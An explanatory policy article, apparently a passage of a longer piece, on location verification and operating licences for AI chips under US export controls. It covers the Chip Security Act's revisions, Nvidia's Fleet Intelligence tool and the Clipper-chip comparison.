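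Chip owners may also want to use the location check. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add it in software so that owners could prove their chips were not in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that such proof could make it easier to comply with export rules.

### What the verifier learns

The verifier can check a chip's signature with the public key, so it does not need a copy of the private key. Clipper's escrow agencies, by contrast, had to store secret keys. A thief who copied the verifier's list of public keys could not use it to impersonate a chip or decrypt anything.

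From a successful check, the verifier learns which chip's key signed the reply and the maximum distance to the signer. The check does not reveal a street address or what data the chip is processing.

The check also doesn't identify the person using the chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. This is a serious limit because a Chinese company can rent a chip in another country over the internet. A chip in Malaysia would pass every location check even if all its users were in Beijing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes an interim rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November to address such rentals.

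Repeated checks could still produce sensitive records. A list of chips, their owners and their approximate locations would show a competitor or a foreign government how much computing power each company had. Someone who stole the list would learn this but would not gain control of the chips.

### How the check can fail

A chip can reply to a landmark server only when it is switched on and connected. Smuggling typically happens in transit, while the chips are in boxes. If a smuggler installs them in China and never connects them to one of these servers, the verifier receives no reply.

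A missing reply can therefore be a warning sign, but it can also have an innocent cause. Chips break, networks fail and owners put equipment into storage. Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning their operators deliberately keep the machines off outside networks. Investigators would need another way to check these sites, and a way to decide which missing replies justified a visit.

The private key is another possible weakness. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, then use it to answer location checks from a permitted place while the chip ran elsewhere. They propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints, which are physical characteristics of each chip, instead of stored keys. In small tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but it is unclear how well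 the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips.

The check also detects a chip's move only after it has happened. It can show, or at least suggest, that the chip has left its approved location, but it cannot switch the chip off. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, therefore plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating, according to Infobae.

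The office of Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who introduced the Act in the Senate, concedes in a letter that "no tool is foolproof". How useful the check would be depends on what smugglers do now. If they can simply relabel a server and ship it, a check that forces them to extract keys or keep every chip offline would make smuggling slower and more expensive.

### The Chip Security Act

Cotton introduced the bill on 8 May 2025. A week later, four Republican and four Democratic members of the House introduced their version, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). In July the White House also told the government, in its AI Action Plan, to explore location verification.

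The U.S. Senate's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It did not prescribe a technique. Licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substantially different version on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Chips would now need a mechanism that could reliably show whether anyone had illegally diverted them, and location verification was only one of the mechanisms that companies could use. In June, Bill Huizenga, the bill's main sponsor in the House, offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules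 Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic confirmation that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed replies to a landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

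Commerce would decide which mechanisms to require and could set different rules for different regions and companies. The requirements would not cover chips inside the United States or products not meant for data centres. Air-gapped sites could use audits or company confirmations instead of timed replies.

The deadlines and obligations also changed:

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
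|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Commerce may require them |
| First study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adoption of mechanisms the study supports | Commerce must require them within two years of the study | Commerce may require them within two years of the study | Commerce may require them within two years of the study |

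If the June deadlines became law in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the first requirement. It would have until December 2028 to finish the first study of improvements and until December 2030 to require them. It could also decide not to require them.

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, which compares the committee version of the bill with the original, Rehman (2026) suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The timing is consistent with this, since trade groups wrote to the House committee in July 2025 to object to the tracking requirements, and by 29 August an amendment allowed a year instead of 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). But Congress might also have accepted that the original deadline was too short.

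Rehman also points out that periodic inspections need not be a surprise. A company that knows when auditors are coming can arrange what they will see. Commerce could fix this in its regulations, since the bill does not stop it from ordering visits at short notice.

### The clause on kill switches

The 2025 bill would have required the Commerce Department to study ways to check what chips were computing and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The bill did not mention kill switches, but it gave critics a reason to worry about them, because disabling a stolen chip would count as modifying its functionality. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thought it "very possible" that officials would go on to require kill switches, because researchers had recently recommended related controls.

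The June 2026 amendment no longer lists either subject for study, but it does tell Commerce to examine methods of preventing tampering and any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A separate clause states that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device behave differently depending on its location. The clause says the same of mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and another clause says it of location verification that requires physical changes to hardware.

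The clause means that the Act does not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce to do so, and the amendment preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. The CAIS Action Fund therefore overstates the clause when it describes it as an explicit prohibition of kill switches. A court might still take the clause as a sign that Congress did not intend the Act to authorise kill switches, so an official who wanted one would have a weak case under this law alone.

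The CAIS Action Fund also overstates the privacy protection when it argues that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. Under the June amendment, Commerce could verify a chip's location itself. It would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip sent abroad, and it could make companies supply the information.

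The Act made other concessions to companies. In its first report to Congress, due within 210 days, Commerce could recommend looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms. The department could also waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. Before doing so, it would have to show that its existing powers could not deal adequately with competition from foreign chips, and give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis.

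The Act was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved its inclusion in the final defence bill on 3 December. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Her sources said the Act had changed little, but negotiators had not yet released the final text and Congress had not passed the bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances were good.

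### The dispute over feasibility and cost

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Infobae, Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had readily agreed in private technical discussions that they could do it. He added that they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

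Some congressional staff remembered differently. According to a Semafor report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Nvidia told them in 2025 that locating its chips could not be done, would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fake. Both accounts come from people recalling private conversations, which may have concerned different versions of the bill. But the CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", which agrees with Foster's account.

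Part of the disagreement is about what "feasible" means. Developers have built working prototypes of timed checks with Nvidia's H100, but that doesn't prove the checks would work reliably on hundreds of thousands of chips in many countries while smugglers tried to defeat them. The trade groups wanted developers to prove the technology at global scale before Congress required it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the groups oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason for delay.

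Introducing location verification gradually could resolve much of this disagreement. IAPS suggested that chip designers experiment first with chips at particularly high risk of smuggling. The June amendment would similarly let Commerce require timed checks in one region while accepting audits in another.

How long companies need depends largely on whether they have to change the chip itself. A major chip redesign typically takes two to three years, which made the original 180-day deadline look unrealistic. But recent chips already contain what the check needs. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and funds Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key inside its processors. Foster made a similar argument to Reuters in May 2025, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. IAPS estimated that a software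 system could be ready in as little as six months.

Cost estimates vary but are small for this industry. IAPS first estimated that a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. One demonstration on H100 chips used Google's existing cloud servers, so a verifier might not need to buy as many. Even the highest figure is about 0.2 per cent of the value of chips smuggled to China in 2024, which the CAIS Action Fund puts at $5 billion to $7 billion. The server costs do not include staff to investigate missing replies or any foreign sales that chipmakers might lose because of the requirement.

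In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a cost-benefit comparison of timed checks and physical inspections, which it considered the two best methods. CSET found timed checks more cost-effective, and Infobae's report on the research also described them as the cheapest option. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine timed checks with a few inspections.

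Combining timed checks with inspections makes sense because the two methods fail in different ways. A timed check would probably have exposed the dummy servers that smugglers allegedly showed to American inspectors, since a server without the genuine chip could not produce the right signature. An inspector can visit an air-gapped site or discover that a chip is missing even though its key is still being used to answer checks. Inspections are expensive because someone has to travel to each site, so it is sensible to use them where the automatic checks fail or the risk is high.

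### Fleet Intelligence

By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could estimate where its chips were. It had demonstrated the software privately but not released it, TRT World reported. The software, which would be optional for customers, used the chips' security functions and measured communication delays to servers run by Nvidia. Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support two older generations.

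Nvidia presented the product as a tool for data centre operators to monitor the health, integrity and inventory of their chips. According to Infobae, the company launched it that month as Fleet Intelligence and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

This cautious description may have reflected pressure from China as well as from Washington. China's cybersecurity regulator had already asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any and argued publicly in 2025 against backdoors and kill switches. Advertising an anti-smuggling tool might have made Chinese customers more suspicious just as the Trump administration was preparing to let Nvidia sell them H200 chips.

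Nvidia still avoided the question when MIT Technology Review asked in early October 2026. The company replied that the diversion of controlled American products was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already had.

On 12 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, though the company says it complies with export law. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and he was due to answer questions from House committees on 1 December.

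On 30 November, the day before that hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds specialise in renting out computing power for AI. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* explains that the providers would use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

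The timing suggests that political pressure prompted the decision, since the underlying technology was nearly a year old and Congress was deciding whether to make something like it compulsory. Nvidia's announcement also weakened the claim that location checks were infeasible. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That deployment is much larger than a laboratory demonstration, but it doesn't show how well the tool works against a customer who wants to deceive it.

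The requirement applies to specialist cloud providers outside the United States, not to every foreign buyer, so a shell company posing as an ordinary business could fall outside it. Customers also install the software themselves, so Nvidia will need to detect when someone removes it and decide how to respond. It could refuse further sales or alert the Commerce Department, but neither would recover chips that had already gone missing.

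Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore, is the kind of customer that the new policy covers. Fleet Intelligence might have revealed whether chips left Megaspeed's data centres for China. If Chinese companies had instead rented the chips over the internet, the tool would have shown the chips in the data centres where they were supposed to be.

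## Operating licences that could switch AI chips off

An operating licence would let somebody stop a diverted chip, whereas a location check can only help to find it. The licence is a small digital file that permits one chip to run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. Without a valid file, the chip either does not run or runs at reduced speed. The operating licence is separate from the export licence that a company needs to ship the chip abroad.

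A licence that could stop a whole AI chip is still only a proposal, but some companies already sell products with similar controls. Intel On Demand makes customers buy a licence to unlock certain functions of an Intel chip, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Secure boot, a common feature of personal computers, stops a machine from starting if its basic software lacks a trusted signature.

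### The CNAS design

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes putting a security module, a small protected component, in every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware, or built-in software, was genuine and up to date. Where the rules required an operating licence, the module would also check that the chip had a valid one. If either check failed, it would block the chip from operating. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences and renew them periodically.

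The issuer would sign each licence with a private key, and the chip would check the signature with the matching public key. The chip would therefore not need to contain any secret that could produce a new licence.

CNAS left much of the detail open. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simpler version that a manufacturer could add through a firmware update. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip then does the following:

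1. When it starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the signature, the chip's identity and the allowance. It also checks that the licence's number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It permanently records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice.
4. It subtracts clock cycles from the allowance as it works. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

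Petrie's sample licence allows a million billion cycles, which would last about eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. A 90-day licence would need nearly 12 times as many. The chip does not have to be online, because an owner with air-gapped machines could e-mail a list of chips to the regulator and load the new licences by hand.

### A 90-day licence in practice

Suppose a company in Malaysia runs 10,000 chips on licences that expire after 90 calendar days, and an American regulator issues them.

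In a normal renewal, the company's software sends the regulator a list of its chips on day 80. The regulator confirms that the company is still authorised and signs 10,000 new licences, which the chipmaker's servers deliver. On day 90 each chip switches to its new licence without the company's customers noticing.

If an inspector finds 500 chips missing on day 30 of their 90-day licences and the regulator suspects smuggling, it can refuse to renew the licences but cannot cancel them. The missing chips can therefore run for another 60 days. If the company has only moved them to another building, it has those 60 days to prove it. A seven-day licence would give smugglers less time to use the chips, but also give an innocent owner less time to appeal.

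In Petrie's design, licences count clock cycles, and a chip loses whatever remains of a partly used licence when it loses power. A smuggler has to unplug a chip to ship it, so the chip would need a new licence on arrival unless it had a spare one in memory. But an honest owner who had a power cut on day 2 of a 90-day licence would also lose the remaining 88 days.

Each restart would also use up some of the chip's permanent memory. Petrie suggests recording used licences with spare electronic fuses, which a chip can burn but not restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse and the chip never restarted, 100 fuses would last almost 25 years with 90-day licences but less than two years with weekly ones.

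If smugglers divert new chips in transit, the chips may have no licence. The smugglers would have to get one by lying to the regulator, perhaps through the shell company that bought the chips. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) therefore suggests combining licences with location verification, so that the regulator has some evidence of where a chip is before licensing it.

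**An outage at the issuer.** A cyberattack shuts down the regulator's licensing system from day 75 to day 105, so the company cannot renew on day 80. Its 10,000 chips stop on day 90 and stay idle for at least 15 days, although nobody has accused the company of anything. If all owners renewed on the last day and their expiry dates were evenly spread, a third of all licensed chips would be idle by the end of the outage.

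The chip can't distinguish an outage from a refusal, because in both cases no valid licence arrives. Any extra running time allowed for outages therefore also gives a smuggler longer to use the chip.

In its December 2024 paper, CNAS states that licensing does not imply an ability to shut chips down remotely at will, and that the paper does not advocate one. A licensed chip keeps running until its licence expires, so an intruder who controlled the issuer for an afternoon could not stop a chip with 60 days left. But an issuer that kept refusing renewals could stop every chip in this example within 90 days.

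Some advocates want a regulator to be able to switch chips off by withholding licences. Petrie suggests that regulators could delay licences more broadly if a frontier AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies. Under these proposals, a company could lose the use of its chips even if it had not smuggled anything.

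### Stolen keys and captured issuers

Someone who stole the issuer's private key could forge licences for smuggled chips. They could not use the key to see what anyone's chips were computing or to cancel another owner's existing licence.

Petrie's design contains one possible exception. A chip accepts only licence numbers higher than those it has already used. If a thief forged a licence with the highest possible number and loaded it onto somebody else's chip, the chip would reject every genuine licence afterwards. The thief would first need access to the victim's machines, and a designer could prevent the attack by limiting how much the number can increase from one licence to the next.

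Replacing a stolen key would be difficult. In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it with an update, but people using forged licences would not install the update. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* instead suggests keeping the public key in memory that nobody can modify. This would stop an owner from substituting a different key, but it would also stop the issuer from replacing the key after a theft, unless the chip had come with a spare.

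The issuer would also have to use its private key constantly. If a million chips had 90-day licences, the issuer would sign about 11,000 licences a day. It could keep the key inside a tamper-resistant device that signs licences without revealing it, but an intruder who could send requests to that device might still get false licences signed.

The manufacturer uses another important key to sign firmware. Someone who stole it could make firmware that skipped the licence check. They could also make firmware that harmed the chip's owner, if they could get it installed. Manufacturers of chips with secure boot already have to protect such a key, but licensing would give smugglers a new reason to steal it.

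Someone who took control of the licence issuer would be more dangerous to lawful users than someone who stole its signing key. An intruder might take over the approval system, or a government in a trade dispute might order the issuer to refuse renewals to companies in the other country. Neither would need a copy of the key. Once the issuer stopped signing renewals, customers' chips would stop working as their licences ran out.

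Better protection against hackers could help prevent the intruder's takeover but not the government's order, which might be legal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* acknowledges both dangers and notes that an agency with this much control would attract attackers even if it never misused its power.

### Proposed safeguards

**Several independent signers.** Petrie suggests requiring more than one regulator to sign each licence, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. Each signer would have a complete key of its own, unlike Clipper's two escrow agencies, which each held half of a key. The number of signatures required affects the risks of forgery and refusal differently:

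| Signatures required | Keys a forger must steal | Refusals that block a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

Requiring all three signatures gives the best protection against forgery, but it lets any one signer cut off a lawful user. Requiring two of three protects against both risks better than a single issuer does, and it keeps the system running if one signer has an outage.

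This protection depends on the signers being independent. Three agencies of one government could all receive the same order. CNAS suggests that both governments and companies might have to agree to a licence. Signers in different countries would be harder still to coerce together, but they might disagree about which customers deserved a licence. If one manufacturer could change the firmware alone, it could remove the requirement for several signatures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* therefore raises the possibility that chips could reject changes to the mechanism unless several international parties approved them.

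**Grace periods.** A chip could keep running for a while after its licence expired, or its owner could store a spare licence. In the Malaysian example, a 30-day grace period would have carried the company through the outage. But it would also have let the 500 missing chips run for 90 days after the inspector's visit instead of 60. Owners might also stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To limit this, Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators ask for a signed report from the chip (an attestation) that it has used its earlier ones.

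A chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping. At a tenth of normal speed, a company's chips could perhaps keep an essential service going during a licensing outage. But 500 smuggled chips would do the work of 50, so smuggling would still bring some benefit. A designer could instead restrict only the links between chips. This would hamper large training runs, which need fast links, more than small jobs on a single chip.

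Publishing the design of the licensing mechanism would let customers check what information it collected and who could stop their chips. Manufacturers might worry that publication would expose trade secrets or help attackers find flaws. They could reduce both risks by publishing only that part of the chip's design.

A published design also cannot prove that a factory built the chip as described. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for checking that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture, and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Customers who distrusted the manufacturer would therefore need evidence about the finished chips as well as the published design.

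**Outside testing.** Petrie wants researchers with no ties to chipmakers to attack the system before anyone relies on it, because manufacturers may prioritise keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to customers. He also proposes rewards, possibly funded by the manufacturers, for people who report flaws privately. CNAS also recommends a government testing programme, starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of existing AI chips.

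Testing would take time and money, and a flaw found after release could be hard to fix. Petrie points out that if an official firmware version has a flaw, anyone who still has that version can exploit it indefinitely. The manufacturer can prevent updated chips from going back to the old version, but it cannot easily make a smuggler install the update.

Petrie would also have the regulator decide who gets a licence, because the chipmaker might approve a bad customer to avoid bad publicity. The regulator would sign the licences, and the chipmaker would only deliver the files. A regulator has its own interests too, so *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends legal limits on the regulator's powers and a right to challenge its decisions in court. Enforcement would be slower if a suspected smuggler could keep chips running during an appeal.

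### Feasibility, tampering and privacy

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, described an early version of licensing in a January 2024 working paper. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* summarises it, the system needs licences, a meter for the chip's work, and a way to slow or stop the chip. The meter could count elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory.

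The RAND paper's subtitle refers to technical solutions that could exempt chips from export controls. The Commerce Department had asked in October 2023 for such ideas, including hardware that could limit the training of large AI models with worrying capabilities. A company that added a licensing mechanism to its chips might therefore be able to sell to customers it could not otherwise supply.

Estimates of how long the work would take vary with the protection required. Petrie thought in 2024 that developers could build a firmware proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year. Judging from Nvidia's documentation, he thought its H100 already had the most important security features, though he could not tell how much memory was free for recording used licences. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to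 four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

Petrie's faster version would leave a chip open to physical attacks. He accepted this because an attack that needs expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip may not be practical for thousands of chips. He credits Kulp and colleagues with the idea of comparing several meters, so that tampering with one would cause a mismatch. The chip could then discard the rest of its licence.

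*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* came out of an August 2024 workshop. Kulp and Petrie are among its authors, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work, but it covers unsolved problems at much greater length. An owner trying to defeat the licence check may have unlimited time alone with the chip, and the tools for examining and altering chips are getting cheaper.

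Manufacturers could put a chip inside an enclosure that detects tampering and deletes the keys the chip needs to start. Some commercial security devices already erase their keys this way. But an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure would have to let out a lot of heat without leaving an opening for an attacker. A sealed enclosure could also prevent data centre staff from repairing faults.

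False alarms would be another problem. If one enclosure in 10,000 wrongly detected tampering each month, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about ten chips a month, and each loss could interrupt a training job running on many others. The loss would be permanent if the response to tampering damaged the chip, and proposed responses include blowing internal fuses, releasing acid onto the silicon and igniting a thin layer of reactive metal.

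An attacker might also wait until the chip had no power, when electronic sensors would not work. Batteries could keep the sensors running during shipping. Designers could also derive a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so that opening it would destroy the key even with the power off. Researchers have developed many of these protections for much smaller devices and would have to adapt them to AI chips.

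Licensing requires less information about users than many other forms of oversight. The chip can enforce its limit without reporting what it is computing, and the issuer may need only a list of chips and their owners. But the issuer could demand to know each chip's location and purpose before renewing a licence, and owners would find it hard to refuse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends covering only the highest-risk hardware. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end data-centre AI chips, so such a rule would not have to affect ordinary computers or telephones.

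### Foster's plan for 2027

Representative Bill Foster, who designed computer chips during his earlier career as a physicist, told Reuters in May 2025 that he would soon introduce a bill. It would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

Foster now plans a licensing requirement for 2027 that would make each advanced processor verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. He said in November 2026 that the Megaspeed scandal had increased support among his colleagues for chip security measures.

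The bill's effect would depend largely on when a chip had to verify its licence. If it did so only when it started, a smuggler could keep it running by never switching it off. If the licence could expire during use, a smuggled chip would stop, but so would a lawful customer's chip if a long outage prevented renewal. The bill would also have to specify who issued the licences and whether a company could appeal.

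A law passed in 2027 would have little effect on chips already in China. Petrie suggests the government could press lawful owners to update older chips by making the update a condition of future purchases, but smugglers would have no reason to comply. The requirement would mainly affect chips sold after it came into force. If AI chips last around three years, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes, most unlicensed ones would wear out or become obsolete by the early 2030s.

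## What Nvidia and others say the Clipper chip proves

In early August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued against letting anyone switch off AI chips remotely, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. His Nvidia blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, responded to both accusations from China and proposals in Washington.

The week before, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less capable AI chip made for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The regulator claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that the H20 could report its location and be shut down remotely. No public evidence supported this. The accusation came at a bad time for Nvidia,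 because the Trump administration had blocked H20 sales to China in April and allowed them again only in July. Congress was also considering the first version of the Chip Security Act.

Reber denied that Nvidia's chips contained backdoors or kill switches and argued that they never should. He thought hackers would find and exploit any such control, and pointed out that Nvidia's chips run in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. Governments and companies had worked quickly to remove Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws that researchers discovered in ordinary computer processors, and Reber argued that a law requiring a kill switch would instead make companies add a flaw.

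CPO Magazine thought Reber's Clipper comparison was meant for American officials, not the Chinese regulator. This seems right, since a story about the NSA designing a chip with built-in government access would do little to reassure China. Less than two weeks later, *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presented Clipper and the later PRISM surveillance programme as part of a pattern of American spying.

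### What the 1994 flaw allowed

Reber wrote that researchers had found flaws in Clipper that "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software". This is misleading because Clipper was a sealed hardware device, and Matt Blaze's attack did not alter the program inside it. The "malicious party" was the device's own user, who could block investigators' access but could not listen to anyone else's calls.

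Reber could have found better support in the same research. Blaze, and later Frankel and Yung, warned that if the chip shut itself down after too many invalid access fields, an outsider could disable an honest person's telephone. Their warning is close to Reber's argument, but it concerned a possible fix, not the chips they had tested.

Other critics of chip controls misdescribe the flaw in much the same way as Reber. The mistake is easy to make because a flaw in a backdoor sounds like a way for strangers to get in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy claims that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". The 2026 CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* makes the same claim in similar words.

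The error affects the centre's warning that attackers could exploit a location mechanism to find or disable chips in sensitive American systems. That could happen, but Blaze's discovery is not an example of it, because he showed how users could evade key escrow, not how outsiders could abuse it.

CPO Magazine correctly says that the flaw let users keep sending encrypted messages while shutting the government out. But it is wrong that Clipper gave intelligence agencies free access to communications, as the magazine also says. Those agencies did not hold the keys and would have had to request them.

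### The stored keys

Reber had better grounds for his claim that Clipper created centralised vulnerabilities for adversaries to exploit. A thief who obtained both escrow agencies' key halves could have decrypted recordings of any Clipper user's calls.

He also described built-in backdoors as single points of failure. That description fits the room where staff programmed the Clipper chips better than it fits the two escrow agencies, because each agency held only half of every key.

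There is no public record of anyone stealing these keys, and Reber did not claim that anyone had. But this is weak evidence that the system was safe, because so few people used Clipper telephones that a thief would have gained little from their keys. The stored keys would have been a much more attractive target if Clipper had succeeded.

### Public distrust and the reasons for failure

Reber's remaining claim was that the "mere existence" of government backdoors undermined users' confidence in the security of their systems. The 1994 Time poll and the public comments on the draft standard are good evidence of distrust. But many commenters also objected to the secrecy of the cipher, so government access was not their only concern.

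He did not say that distrust alone caused Clipper to fail, though other accounts come closer to that claim. CGTN says a public backlash over privacy ended the plan. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says the plan lost support in the Clinton administration and Congress because of the danger of deliberately weakening security.

Distrust was only one of several causes of the chip's failure. The price of the telephones also put buyers off, and Jarvis and Martin concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign sales did more than technical arguments to end the wider policy. After the chip failed, the administration continued to seek guaranteed access by promoting key recovery.

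Many accounts also make Clipper sound compulsory. AI Frontiers describes it as a proposal that "mandated" a backdoor, and reports that critics were already comparing location checks to Clipper in May 2025, nearly three months before Reber's post. CGTN says that the government wanted the chip in "all electronic devices". *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), which applies the history to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, says that the chip was meant for all telecommunications equipment.

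The Clipper chip was voluntary, so its poor sales are not evidence of what would happen if the law required a feature in every device.

### Software that the user controls

Supporters of location checks pointed out that people already accept similar features in iPhones, which owners can locate and disable after a theft. Reber replied that these are optional software features that the user controls, while a kill switch in a chip would be permanent and outside the user's control. He compared a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He wrote that Nvidia supported monitoring and diagnostic software, provided that the user knew about it and consented.

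This argument combines three differences: whether a feature is in hardware or software, whether the customer can decline it, and whether the customer or someone else controls it. The history of the 1990s gives little reason to think that hardware was the main problem. The government's later key recovery schemes could run in software, and Abelson and colleagues still objected because someone other than the user could recover the keys.

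Nvidia's own tracking software originally fitted Reber's description well. In December 2025, Nvidia described what became Fleet Intelligence as "an opt-in, customer-installed service". The part that ran on customers' machines was to be open source so that customers could inspect it. Nvidia also repeated that its chips had no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware, as PC Guide reported.

The software became less optional in 2026, when Nvidia began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol to become official partners, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Other customers could still decline at that stage, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software.

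The requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November went further and covered every neocloud outside the United States. Bloomberg described the wider compliance overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The requirement is consistent with Reber's opposition to kill switches, since Nvidia presents the tool as a way to monitor chips, not to stop them. The tool is also still software, and customers know about it. But the requirement is hard to reconcile with Reber's defence of optional features controlled by the user. These customers can no longer decline the tool without losing their good standing with Nvidia, and its location records are meant for US government audits as well as for the chips' owners.

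Some customers may accept the tool willingly. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval to buy chips. Companies made a similar bargain in 1996, when they promised to develop key recovery in return for easier exports, which the government would have withheld if they had refused.

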